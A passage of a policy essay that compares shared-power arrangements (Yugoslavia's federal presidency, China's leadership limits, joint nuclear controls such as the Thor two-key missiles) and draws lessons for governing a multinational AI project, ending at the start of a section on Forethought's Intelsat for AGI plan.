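Slobodan Milošević took control of Serbia's Communist Party in 1987. Rallies of his supporters forced out the leaders of Vojvodina in October 1988 and of Montenegro in January 1989, and his allies replaced them. During 1989 Serbia suppressed the autonomy of its two provinces, Vojvodina and Kosovo. Whoever controlled a republic or province could influence its choice of delegate to the federal presidency, so Milošević gained votes there without being a member.

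Serbia's own delegate, Borisav Jović, also took instructions from Milošević. ICTY's *Borisav Jović* quotes him as saying that nobody could take an important decision in Serbia without Milošević. In ICTY's *Stjepan Mesić*, Croatia's member recalls that Jović would leave the room when a decision was due, and that he would joke to Jović, "Say hello to Milošević." Jović had an interest in blaming Milošević, who had later thrown him out of the party, and Mesić was a political enemy of both. But the two men were on opposite sides and gave the court much the same account.

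| Members voting with Serbia | Votes the bloc still needed to pass a decision | Votes outside the bloc | Could the bloc stop a decision that needed five votes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 | No |
| Vojvodina | 3 | 6 | No |
| Vojvodina and Montenegro | 2 | 5 | Only if an outsider abstained or joined it |
| Vojvodina, Montenegro and Kosovo | 1 | 4 | Yes |

With three votes, Serbia could already block any decision that required six. Kosovo's vote would give it a fourth, enough to block every decision. But until March 1991 Kosovo's member, Riza Sapunxhiu, still decided for himself how to vote, so Serbia could not count on him.

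### The vote on emergency powers, March 1991

On 9 March 1991 opposition supporters held a large demonstration in Belgrade, the capital of both Serbia and Yugoslavia. That evening officials telephoned the members of the presidency for their votes on using the army. Drnovšek and Mesić refused, but others agreed, and troops moved into the streets. Jović's diary, as quoted in Peščanik's *The break up of Yugoslavia, part II*, suggests that the decision came before the votes. He writes that he ordered the defence minister, General Veljko Kadijević, to send the army out, and that the presidency would approve Serbia's request the next day.

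An earlier diary entry shows the same habit forming. Milošević wanted military help in Kosovo, and Kadijević and his chief of staff replied that they would need a new decision from the presidency. Kadijević still agreed to send five helicopters over Kosovo's capital as a show of force.

Three days after the Belgrade demonstration, the generals asked for much more. At sessions in the army's headquarters on 12, 14 and 15 March, Kadijević asked the presidency to declare a state of emergency throughout Yugoslavia, mobilise some units and disarm forces he considered illegal. A referendum and a new constitution were to follow within six months. The members for Serbia, Vojvodina and Montenegro supported him, but those for Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia-Herzegovina, Macedonia and Kosovo did not, so the proposal failed by five votes to three.

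Some of the five took considerable personal risks. Bosnia's member, Bogić Bogićević, was himself a Serb, and callers had threatened to kill his family. Sapunxhiu also received threats, and both his sons were serving in the army whose proposal he rejected.

On 14 March Jović used the voting rules against the majority by announcing that he and two colleagues would stop taking part in military decisions. Some of those decisions needed six votes and only five members were left, so he declared that the presidency could no longer command the armed forces. Drnovšek replied that Jović could resign like anyone else but could not dissolve the presidency by himself. After the final vote the next day, Jović resigned, followed by the members for Vojvodina and Montenegro.

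Drnovšek suspected that the resignations were meant to create a power vacuum for the army to fill. The remaining five members therefore met on 16 March to show that the presidency still existed, a meeting that required all five to attend. By 18 March they had heard nothing from the high command for three days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yugoslav Leadership Shows Clear Sign of Crumbling* (1991).

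That Monday Serbia's parliament voted 207 to 9 to dismiss Sapunxhiu and also rejected Jović's resignation. Macedonia's member, Vasil Tupurkovski, protested that Serbia had no right to remove Kosovo's delegate. Serbia installed a replacement anyway, whom Drnovšek calls a puppet. This changed the split from five to three against Serbia to four to four, so Serbia could now block any decision. It still could not have passed the state of emergency without the vote of Bogićević or another of the remaining four members.

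The army did not stage a coup that month. Drnovšek could only guess why, and mentions American pressure and Kadijević's reluctance to decide. He also told Vasovic (1992), in the interview *Kadijevic Cussed and Yelled*, that Kadijević had visited Moscow between the sessions, but Drnovšek had heard this only from Yugoslavia's prime minister. The generals had asked for the presidency's authorisation three times in four days, so a lawful order evidently still mattered to them.

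### The blocked rotation and the loss of the army

On 15 May 1991 it was Croatia's turn to chair the federal presidency, but its member, Mesić, received only four of the five votes he needed. The Los Angeles Times' *Serbs Again Block Croatian as President* (1991) reported that Serbia, Vojvodina and Kosovo voted against him. Montenegro's delegate abstained, with the excuse that the federal parliament had not yet confirmed the republic's permanent member. Parliament confirmed that member on 16 May, but the presidency deadlocked again the next day, and Mesić walked out with the members for Slovenia and Macedonia. The deadlock left Yugoslavia without a head of state and its army without a commander-in-chief.

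Serbia needed only four votes to keep Mesić out because the rules required a vote to install him. If the chair had passed to him automatically, blocking him would have taken five. The vote had been a formality for ten years, so nobody had much reason to notice the difference.

Serbia's leaders did have reason to fear Mesić, because Croatia had announced that it would secede unless the republics agreed on a looser union, and he would have commanded the army meant to hold the country together. But blocking him gave the other republics more reason to leave. The Los Angeles Times' *Yugoslavia Leadership Falls Apart* (1991) described the presidency as the last significant federal institution apart from the army, and without it the republics had no forum to negotiate in. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence on 25 June. Mesić took the chair a few days later, under pressure from European governments,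 but by then he could not control the army.

Kadijević had already decided which members of the presidency to obey. In his memoirs he calls some members representatives of the enemy, and says that the army avoided written orders because copies would have reached them. On 3 October 1991 the four members for Serbia, Montenegro and the two provinces claimed the right to act as the whole presidency. Four votes had never been enough to pass a decision, but the army's general staff accepted the claim and treated the four as a majority.

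The other republics had little means of resisting. Each had once run and paid for its own Territorial Defence, a reserve force for fighting an invader. In 1987 the army put these forces under its own regional commanders. In 1990, Drnovšek writes, the army worked with the Serbian leadership to disarm them. Bosnia's force shrank from about 293,000 soldiers at the start of 1987 to 86,000 by the end of 1991. Slovenia, which had kept some of its weapons, won independence after ten days of fighting, while Croatia and Bosnia went through long wars.

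Better voting rules might not have saved Yugoslavia. Its Communist Party had split in January 1990, its economy was in crisis, and its republics had elected governments with incompatible aims. According to Jović's diary, he and Milošević were already discussing in June 1990 how to expel Slovenia and part of Croatia, and Milošević suggested barring both republics' presidency members from the vote on expulsion. An automatic handover and secure seats in the presidency could not have reconciled these governments, but they would have made it harder for the army to pass off one side's orders as lawful.

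### China's limits on its leaders

In China the Communist Party has authority over the state. The Party's most powerful body is the Politburo Standing Committee, which has had between five and nine members in recent decades and leads a Politburo of about 25. Mao Zedong turned on many of his colleagues and dominated both bodies until he died in 1976. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, blamed the disasters of those years on a system that put too much power in one person's hands.

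As *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018) recounts, Deng and his colleagues introduced fixed terms of office, a mandatory retirement age and regular party meetings, and delegated authority from the party to government agencies. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. By the 2000s, an unwritten convention also required leaders aged 68 or over to retire at the next party congress. Members of the Standing Committee divided the main posts among themselves, with one running the government, another the legislature and another party discipline. Brookings' *Chinese Politics in the Xi Jinping Era* (2016) says that observers regarded Jiang Zemin, who led the party from 1989, and his successor Hu Jintao as "first among equals".

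The term limit covered only one of the leader's three posts, China's largely ceremonial presidency. Power comes from the other two, party general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Neither the constitution nor the party's charter limited how many terms a person could serve in these two posts. Jiang gave up the party leadership in 2002 but kept the military chairmanship for two more years.

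Still, Jiang did hand over to Hu, and in 2012 Hu handed all his party and military posts to Xi Jinping. *China in Xi's "New Era"* treats these peaceful successions as the central part of the effort and a rare achievement in a communist system, where leaders had usually stayed in office until they died or their colleagues overthrew them.

### Xi Jinping and the end of the limits

Xi began an anti-corruption campaign soon after taking office. Its targets included Zhou Yongkang, a retired member of the Standing Committee, although retired members had previously seemed safe from prosecution. Xi also took charge of party commissions that set policy in fields his colleagues had once run. *China: The Superpower of Mr. Xi*, published by the online magazine ChinaFile, concluded that Xi now ranked above his colleagues, whereas Jiang and Hu had been first among equals.

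Some specialists expected the old conventions to restrain Xi Jinping. *China: The Struggle at the Top*, also from ChinaFile, discusses a forecast by the political scientist Cheng Li that a party rule would force Xi to give a rival faction most of the seats in the next Politburo. The reviewer doubted that the party was divided into two clear camps. When the new Politburo took office in 2017, Xi's associates held most of the seats.

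In March 2018 China's legislature removed the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions. Xi could legally have kept his two stronger posts without this change. But he had publicly removed the best-known limit on his rule, and no colleague punished him for it.

Xi took a third term as party leader in October 2022, at the age of 69, and as president the following March. Li Keqiang and Wang Yang left the Standing Committee, although both were young enough to stay. General Zhang Youxia, who was past 70, kept his seat on the Politburo and became the senior vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. Xi could now apply or waive the retirement age as he chose.

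Zhang did not keep his position for long. The commission formed in 2022 had seven members including Xi, who has since removed five of the other six. Defence minister Li Shangfu went first, in 2023. Miao Hua, who oversaw political work in the armed forces, and vice chairman He Weidong followed in 2025. In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations of Zhang and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Both lost their seats on the state commission in late August, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026), and the party expelled them on 21 September. Of the original seven, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin are still active, according to the Free Press Journal's *Xi Jinping Cleanses High Command*.

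According to Xinhua's official announcement, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), the Politburo approved the Central Military Commission's reports on the two cases. The commission that reported on Zhang thus consisted of his former chairman and one other officer.

The party accused both men of exceptionally large-scale corruption, disloyalty and forming "cliques and factions", according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*. Outsiders cannot check the charges, and the corruption may well be real. But colleagues who wanted to restrain a leader would first have to talk privately and agree to act together, and the party can punish that as forming a faction. Zhang had long seemed to be Xi's closest ally in the military. His fall could mean that Xi had no rivals left or that he feared one, but either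 way Zhang's command did not protect him.

### Did China ever have collective rule?

There are two main explanations for how easily the limits fell. Leber, Carothers and Reichert (2023), in *When Can Dictators Go It Alone*, point to the "old guard", meaning retired leaders, party elders and other members of the outgoing generation. In data on leadership changes in many authoritarian regimes, they find that a new leader is less likely to take personal control when the old guard can still oversee him. The old guard can do this through a formal body or through officials who owe them their careers.

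Atherton, in *Archetypes of Autocracy*, summarises how the argument applies to China. A power-sharing system took shape after Mao and lasted more than three decades. By 2012 the elders who had checked Hu were old and often retired, and Hu himself was too unpopular to keep any influence over his successor. That left Xi free to consolidate power. On this account, his purges resulted from his dominance rather than creating it.

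The ages of the elders support this explanation. Jamestown Foundation's *Political Factions and Spicy Ginger* found only two surviving Standing Committee members from Deng's generation, and both were 97. But it also said Jiang and Hu had networks of supporters, and Jiang lived until 2022. If retired leaders were the safeguard, something other than death had stopped them from using their influence. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the wider data, because a successor who is already strong can push the old guard aside.

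The political scientists Joseph Torigian and Victor Shih doubt that there was much collective rule to lose. Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022) examines the power struggles that followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao. He finds that the winners relied far more on personal prestige, damaging material about their rivals, and control of soldiers and police than on votes in party bodies. In *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022), Shih argues that the ageing Mao promoted people too compromised or inexperienced to threaten him. The veterans of the revolution regained control after his death, but few strong leaders followed them. Once the veterans were gone, an ambitious successor faced colleagues with little power of their own.

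The events of 1989 fit the sceptics' account. Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary and official leader, opposed using martial law against protesters in Beijing. Deng no longer sat on the Standing Committee, but he chaired the military commission, and a secret party decision of 1987 had given him the last word on major questions. Nobody was in a position to restrain Deng and the other elders, who imposed martial law and removed Zhao. They had forced out the previous general secretary, Hu Yaobang, two years earlier.

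Both sides agree that powerful individuals enforced the rules, but they disagree about what to call the result. Leber and colleagues see a real system of power-sharing that its guardians became too weak to defend. Torigian and Shih argue that the rules described a balance of power among particular people and had little force apart from it. The period between Deng's death in 1997 and Xi's rise is the hardest to judge, when the leaders were weaker and mostly followed the conventions.

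A clear case in which the Standing Committee refused Jiang or Hu something he badly wanted, and held to its refusal, would help settle the question. Chile's junta left minutes that record such refusals, but the Standing Committee's minutes are secret, so the lack of a known case proves little. The sceptics explain the 1980s better, but Leber and colleagues explain more of Hu's decade, since Hu was plainly constrained and surrounded by Jiang's protégés. In both accounts, the written limits play only a small part.

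### The five questions, side by side

| Question | Yugoslavia's presidency | China's party leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Who could act alone? | No single member. From October 1991 four members could, with the army's support | Deng on major questions in the 1980s, and Xi by 2022 at the latest |
| What could the others withhold? | Votes, recruits and, in a few republics, armed men | Votes in committee and the backing of retired leaders |
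| Could they learn of a breach in time? | Usually, except for the army's unwritten orders | The 2018 change was public, but they could learn of an investigation too late to stop it |
| Could one member capture seats? | Yes, by changing the government that sent the delegate | Yes, through promotions, retirements and purges |
| What happened if nobody could agree? | The chair stayed empty and the army carried on | After 2018 the leader stayed in office |

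In both countries it mattered greatly which side had to gather votes. Until 2018 a Chinese president had to leave after two terms unless somebody changed the constitution. Afterwards he stayed unless somebody organised to remove him, which is much more dangerous than letting his term expire. In Yugoslavia the incoming chairman had to win a vote, so his opponents could block him by withholding their votes. An AI project would be safer if its director's authority expired on a fixed date and the successor took over without anyone's approval.

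Control over who fills the seats on a collective body is harder to protect than the dates in its schedule. Slovenia's voters had elected Drnovšek directly, with about 57 percent of the vote, so Milošević had no easy way to replace him. Kosovo's seat was vulnerable because Serbia's parliament could claim the right to fill it. Some members of an AI board might similarly depend on the strongest member for electricity, loans or military protection. The board's charter could count the votes of such states together, or forbid anyone to replace a delegate during a dispute. Neither rule would help much if the strongest member could change a dependent state's government, as Milošević did in Montenegro.

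Yugoslavia also shows that an organisation can keep operating when the members who command it are deadlocked. The army kept its tanks and officers when the presidency split, and Kadijević chose which half to obey. The engineers and security staff at an AI data centre would face the same choice if a board divided four to four. They could side with whichever members they preferred if the system kept running during a deadlock, but if it shut down unless a full majority renewed its permission to run, they would have to break the rule openly before they could help either side. A minority could still exploit such a rule, much as Jović tried to disable the presidency.

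Early warning would not have saved either leadership. Every member of Yugoslavia's presidency knew that Serbia had replaced Sapunxhiu, and the proposal to remove China's term limits was public. In China, nearly 3,000 legislators could have voted no, and a few dozen senior officials could have objected earlier. Everyone who preferred a limited leader would have gained if someone else had resisted, but anyone who resisted risked his career and perhaps his freedom. A large group may therefore resist less than a small one in which each member knows that the outcome depends on him. Drnovšek, for example, went to Belgrade on 16 March 1991, half expecting a coup, because the presidency could not meet without him.

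China's elders had been willing to act, but their authority was personal. It came from the revolution and decades of favours, and they could not pass it on to the next generation. An AI agreement that relied on the prestige of the leaders who negotiated it would also weaken as those leaders left office.

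## Nuclear weapons under joint control: three arrangements compared

Yugoslavia's generals asked the presidency for an order, but they had the tanks even without one. Governments that share control of nuclear weapons face the same problem, because a party that needs permission to use the weapons may already have them. In 1943, while still developing the atomic bomb, Britain and the United States agreed that neither would use it without the other's consent. Four former Soviet republics made a similar agreement in December 1991 about the weapons they had inherited. From 1958 to 1963, Britain hosted American-built Thor missiles that needed a British and an American officer to turn separate keys.

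Britain's 1943 veto rested only on a written agreement. Ukraine's 1991 veto had some physical backing because many of the missiles were on its soil, but the means of launching them were in Moscow. The veto over the Thor missiles was built into the launch equipment.

### Britain's consent to the bomb

Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943, merging British and American work on an atomic bomb. Britain had started its work early in the war, but only the United States could spare the factories and money to build a bomb. A Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian officials oversaw the joint work from Washington.

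The United States gained its own veto, over Britain's commercial use of atomic energy after the war. Arneson's State Department summary, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, quotes the clause in which Churchill gave up any commercial interest beyond what the American president considered fair.

In the spring of 1945 the Americans needed Britain's consent to use the bomb against Japan. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) reconstructs how they got it. Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, Britain's military representative on the Combined Policy Committee, alerted London on 30 April. Churchill took about three weeks to comment and almost another month to return the draft reply with minor changes. He initialled the final text on 1 July. Three days later Wilson told the committee that Britain agreed, and the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting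 of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) cover the matter in a few lines. Britain consented to the bomb's use against Japan without limiting the targets or the number of bombs.

The Americans therefore kept their promise, but it was easy to keep. Nobody had tested an atomic bomb before 16 July, so Churchill's slow replies did not delay an attack. Hymans finds it hard to imagine that Britain could simply have vetoed the bombing if the Americans were determined to go ahead. Britain sent a scientist and an officer to Tinian, the Pacific island from which the bombers took off. They flew behind the plane that bombed Nagasaki, but only as observers with no means of stopping the attack.

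Historians disagree about why Britain consented so readily. The official historians John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing thought that Britain was too weak to object and that it hoped to earn American cooperation after the war. Others, including Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein, argue that Churchill wanted the bomb as a weapon against Soviet pressure. Hymans rejects both explanations. He argues that Churchill wanted the closest possible union with the United States. Churchill had written of the Americans in 1944, "I have no fear that they will maltreat us or cheat us." Hymans also argues that Churchill saw the bomb as little more than a bigger explosive until he read the full test report on 22 July, after he had given Britain's consent.

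Hymans infers much of this from Churchill's delays, which could equally mean that a busy prime minister saw no point in arguing. But on 18 July, after hearing that the test had worked, Churchill urged President Harry Truman to soften the surrender terms for Japan, which suggests he thought Britain had some say in the Pacific war.

Churchill's main atomic advisers had understood the stakes much earlier. In 1944 Sir John Anderson, who ran the British project, proposed studying international control of atomic energy and soon inviting the Soviet Union to help design it. He also wanted to brief the War Cabinet and the military chiefs, and Churchill wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin of Anderson's memo. Anderson's circle then arranged for the physicist Niels Bohr to make the case to Churchill in person, but Churchill kept interrupting him. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington,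 later suggested to the US secretary of war, on his own initiative, giving Japan 48 hours' warning, but the Americans gave no such warning.

No one can know whether Britain could have changed American policy, because the only person who could use its veto did not want to try. Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill as prime minister less than two weeks before Hiroshima, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon. A state's veto over an AI system could similarly depend on one official who does not yet understand what the system can do, especially if secrecy keeps better-informed colleagues out of the decision.

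### How Britain lost its veto

The Quebec Agreement had served a wartime project, and after Japan's surrender Britain and the United States wanted different things from each other. Britain was starting its own atomic programme and needed American knowledge of how to build and run the plants. In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a short statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". Attlee thought this covered plant designs. Truman replied that it covered only basic science, and that he would not have signed it otherwise.

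According to Arneson, Attlee complained that Britain had voluntarily given up atomic work at home during the war. That decision made sense while German bombers were within range, but it left Britain with no plants of its own when the partnership deteriorated. An AI project that asks members to stop training their own frontier models would expose them to the same risk.

In August 1946 the Atomic Energy Act, also called the McMahon Act, tightly restricted what the United States could share with other countries. Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Secrecy had made the agreement easy to reach in wartime, but it also meant that legislators could not take Britain's rights into account when they passed the act.

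A new agreement would have had to be public, because the United Nations Charter requires members to register their treaties. American officials feared that publicity would upset the UN talks on international control, where the United States had proposed the Baruch Plan. Negotiations between the two governments stalled.

Britain still had uranium ore, which the American programme was running short of. From July 1946 the two countries divided new ore equally, and Britain, which could not yet use its share, built up a stockpile of about 3,200 tons.

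*Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* describes Forrestal's meeting in November 1947 with Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, and two leading senators. Lovett explained that Britain had wanted the veto partly because it feared reprisals if the Americans used the bomb in a European war. He planned to scrap the veto and have most of the British uranium moved to Canada, to be stored there or used in the United States. Senator Arthur Vandenberg said that if the talks failed, he would have to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain under the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe.

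The British negotiators had instructions not to give up any of their ore stockpile, but they went home to consult midway through the talks and returned ready to agree. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told Congress's atomic energy committee that the result was better than he had expected. The United States would receive a large part of Britain's stockpile and, for two years, the entire output of the Belgian Congo, the main source of ore. Britain would get information in agreed fields, an exchange that Lovett described as "heavily loaded in our favor".

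The British veto ended on 7 January 1948 under an arrangement called the *modus vivendi*. It took the form of minutes of the Combined Policy Committee, so the Senate did not have to vote on it. The successors of Churchill and Roosevelt removed the veto without asking a legislature, just as the two leaders had created it.

Lovett credited the outcome to frank talk about American production needs and did not mention Marshall aid. Forrestal's memorandum shows that Vandenberg was willing to use aid as a threat, but not that he had to. British ministers would have known without being told that their economy depended on American money. Their uranium gave them leverage over one American programme, while the United States had leverage over Britain's whole recovery. Measuring a member's leverage over an AI project therefore requires examining the member's debts, trade and defence as well as its role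 in AI.

Three years later Attlee tried to recover part of what Britain had lost. Truman had alarmed the allies at a press conference in November 1950 by giving the impression that he might use the bomb in the Korean War, and Attlee flew to Washington. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (Jessup, 1950) records that Truman told Attlee on 7 December that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked for this in writing. Truman refused, saying that if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not improve it.

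Truman's advisers had advised him against any commitment that restricted American action. The next day they drafted a weaker statement for the communiqué, which said only that Truman wished to keep the prime minister informed of developments that might lead to the bomb's use. Seven years earlier, Britain had held a right of consent to that use. American officials then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files.

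Britain regained some influence because American bombers had used airfields on its territory since 1948. In January 1952 the two governments announced that using these bases in an emergency would be a joint decision, though this too was only a statement.

### Four republics, with the launch codes in Moscow

When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, it had strategic (long-range) nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. On 21 December the four republics signed the Agreement on Joint Measures with Respect to Nuclear Weapons. It was one of the founding texts of the Commonwealth of Independent States (1991), the loose association that replaced the Union. Another founding text, in Tech Insider's *The End of the Soviet Union*, put Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the last Soviet defence minister, in temporary charge of the armed forces.

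The Los Angeles Times' *Won't Launch 1st Strike, 4 States Pledge* reported that the leaders still had to settle who could order the weapons' use. Kazakhstan's president wanted a separate agreement on the missiles in his country. On 30 December, in Minsk, the four republics agreed that Russia's president would decide on any use with the agreement of the leaders of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

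They did not share the equipment in the same way. The Soviet leadership had three electronic briefcases for authorising a launch, one each for the head of state, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. When Mikhail Gorbachev resigned on 25 December, his briefcase went to Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, and Shaposhnikov kept the defence minister's. The presidents of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had no briefcase, and the codes that unlocked the missiles also came from Moscow.

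If Yeltsin had wanted to respond to a missile attack, he would have had to get the consent of three other presidents in about half an hour, the flight time of an intercontinental missile. The rule of unanimous consent was therefore hardest to follow in the emergency for which Russia kept its missiles ready. A Russian president who thought he had ten minutes left could have persuaded himself that there was no time to ask the others.

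Ukraine had the largest arsenal of the three smaller partners, with 176 intercontinental missiles and heavy bombers. In April 1992 its president, Leonid Kravchuk, placed the strategic forces in Ukraine under the administrative control of its defence ministry. This gave Ukraine authority over the bases and many of the people who worked there, but it could not launch the missiles.

Ukraine could, however, keep hold of the weapons. In March 1992 Kravchuk stopped returning tactical (short-range) nuclear weapons to Russia, and shipments resumed only after further talks. All the tactical weapons were gone by May, but removing the strategic warheads also required Ukraine's cooperation. Possession thus gave Ukraine a strong veto over removing the weapons and a much weaker one over firing them.

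Ukraine's ability to stop a launch is hard to judge. Its soldiers could have occupied a command post or cut the cables to it if they had known a launch was coming. But a launch order takes minutes to carry out, and Moscow may have been able to fire the missiles without the local crews. Ukraine also could not stop launches from the much larger force in Russia and on Russian submarines, although those formally required its consent too.

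Given time, Ukraine might have replaced the launch controls. It had its own missile industry and skilled engineers, and codes do not protect a weapon indefinitely from a holder who can take it apart. But trying would have taken time, angered both Russia and the United States, and left Ukraine to maintain warheads that Russian laboratories had designed. A member of an AI project that held locked model weights could be in a similar position, though it could work on a copy in private.

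Joint command weakened as the republics formed separate armies and Russia set up its own defence ministry in May 1992, leaving Shaposhnikov with less and less to command. In June 1993 he left to become secretary of Russia's Security Council, and Russia's defence minister took over his part in authorising a launch. The Commonwealth's defence ministers agreed that month to abolish the joint command, though it existed formally until December. After that, Russia's president no longer had to go through a multinational headquarters to use the weapons. Russia never had to overrule Ukraine in a dispute over a launch, because Ukraine's veto had depended on a command that Russia could absorb by changing who held the posts.

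Under agreements made in 1994, Ukraine gave up its strategic warheads in exchange for reactor fuel, financial help and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. The last warheads left in 1996. Ukraine could bargain because it could physically withhold the warheads, but it could not take them back when Russia broke its promise by annexing Crimea in 2014.

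### Two keys for Thor

Thor was an American ballistic missile with a range of about 1,750 miles and a nuclear warhead roughly a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. It could reach Moscow from Britain, while no American missile could yet do so from the United States. Dwight Eisenhower and Harold Macmillan discussed basing such missiles in Britain when they met in Bermuda in March 1957. In February 1958 their governments agreed that any launch would be a joint decision, and the first missiles arrived later that year. The Royal Air Force (RAF) eventually operated 60 of them at 20 air stations.

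American law did not allow an ally to take custody of nuclear warheads, so the two governments split the system. Britain had the missiles and the launch sites, with RAF crews and British guards. The United States owned the warheads, and American personnel at the sites kept control of them. Each country also had its own key:

- The British officer's key started the launch sequence.
- The American officer's key armed the warhead.

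The Americans could not launch the missiles without the British key and crew, and without the American key the British could at most have launched a missile whose warhead would not explode. The missiles lay on their sides in shelters, and crews needed about 15 minutes to raise them and fill them with liquid fuel, so either side would have had time to notice the other preparing to fire.

With Thor, an officer could refuse a launch by not turning his key, and an American government that wanted to ignore a British refusal would first have had to take over an RAF station. In 1945, a British refusal would have worked only if the Americans had chosen to respect it.

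British guards outnumbered the Americans at each site and could still have taken the second key by force. The warhead's safeguards might have delayed them, but the greater deterrent was that Britain would have been attacking the ally it depended on for its defence. American officials came to doubt that a few guards could secure weapons on allied bases, and in 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for those in Europe. With a coded lock, the code can be kept in another country instead of with an officer stationed among the people he may have to refuse.

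Thor stayed in service only until 1963. About a quarter of its launches failed, and its unprotected sites were easy targets. Newer missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from the United States or from submarines made it unnecessary. The two governments retired it without a quarrel over who could fire it.

The two governments never disagreed about a launch either. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the RAF had nearly all the Thors ready to fire, so the system did operate under great tension. But neither government tried to fire over the other's refusal, which is the situation the keys existed to prevent. The crisis also showed that Britain could block a launch from its own soil but had no veto over American decisions that might provoke a Soviet attack on it. Kennedy told Macmillan about the American blockade of Cuba shortly before announcing it and did not ask for his consent.

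### Paper, possession and a key

| Question | Quebec Agreement | Soviet weapons after 1991 | Thor missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could act alone? | The United States, once the bomb worked | Russia, in practice | Neither government |
| What could the others withhold? | A signature and, after the war, uranium | A signature, bases and warheads on their soil | A key, plus the launch crews or the warheads |
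| Could they learn of a breach in time? | Perhaps not | Unlikely | Yes, at the launch site |
| Could one member capture the others' say? | Not directly, but it could bargain it away | Yes, by absorbing the joint command | Only by force |
| What happened if nobody agreed? | No lawful use, but nothing stopped the United States | No lawful use, but Moscow kept the codes | No nuclear launch |

The three cases suggest that a veto lasts longer when members build it into the equipment, but the evidence is weak. Thor's keys worked until the missiles retired, while Britain lost its veto over the bomb within five years and the post-Soviet joint command lasted less than two. However, Thor itself existed for only about five years, and what the stronger partner had to give up differed greatly between the cases.

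The Quebec Agreement covered every atomic bomb the United States might want to use against a third country, while Thor's keys covered only 60 missiles. By the time of Thor, the United States had thousands of other nuclear weapons that it could use without asking Britain, and Britain had bombers carrying its own bombs. Neither country depended on Thor, so each could let the other block it. Strong states may grant reliable vetoes mainly over things they can do without. If so, Thor is weak evidence of whether they would accept a veto over their most important weapon.

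The same doubt applies to AI. A leading state might accept two keys on a jointly owned model while it trains a better one at home. The keys could then work perfectly yet hardly limit that state's power. A veto over the joint model would matter only if the members had no comparable systems elsewhere, or had put those under joint control too.

Timing also limits what a member can get. The United States had the most reason to give Britain a share in the controls in 1943, when it wanted British scientists and the bomb did not yet exist. Britain asked for a promise instead, and by the time it wanted to rely on that promise, the Americans needed British help less. A member that wants physical control over part of an AI system should ask for it before the data centre is running, because installing a second lock later would require the owner's cooperation.

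Thor's lock was in effect a two-of-two key, so the loss or destruction of either side's key would have disabled a missile. A three-of-five key would still work after such a loss, but no single holder would have a veto. The allies could accept the risk with Thor because they had other weapons and did not expect to use this one. Nuclear missiles serve their purpose by being ready to launch, so little is lost by keeping them locked in peacetime. Members would want to use an AI system every day, and two officers cannot approve each of its tasks. The members could reserve their keys for rare decisions, such as training a new model or removing its safeguards, but whoever runs the data centre would then control ordinary use.

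Keys also protect a warhead better than they protect model weights. A government that seized a warhead from a Thor site would have gained only that warhead, and its ally would have been angry and known it was missing. A member that secretly copied the weights could run the system without the other members' keys, provided it had the chips.

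## A multinational AI project: the Intelsat for AGI plan

The Thor keys did not restrict either country's other weapons. A multinational AI project could avoid this problem if its members built their most capable systems only through the project. In January 2026, Forethought published a plan for such a project, called Intelsat for AGI, with a draft treaty. The plan is named after Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its allies ran the first global satellite network.

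Forethought describes the plan as a work in progress that it doesn't expect to develop further. The plan would give other countries real influence over a few decisions and leave the rest to the United States. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that this division might make the project acceptable to Washington and would make it less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy.

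### Members, shares and machines

The plan has nine founders. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence in the "Five Eyes" alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, have essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, is not a founder, because Forethought hopes that China will join. Taiwan could buy shares later as "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount in exchange for its factories.

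Votes follow shares in the project, which Forethought divides as follows:

- 52 percent for the United States
- 15 percent for the other eight founders together
- 10 percent for all countries in good standing, half of it split equally between countries and half by population
- 23 percent for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, though only countries could vote

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it trained no frontier models without permission and did not attack members. It would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

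The project would hire one or more AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's approval to train any model of their own using more than 10^27 operations (single arithmetic steps). Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and the founders would split the encrypted model weights among themselves.

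### What the votes allow

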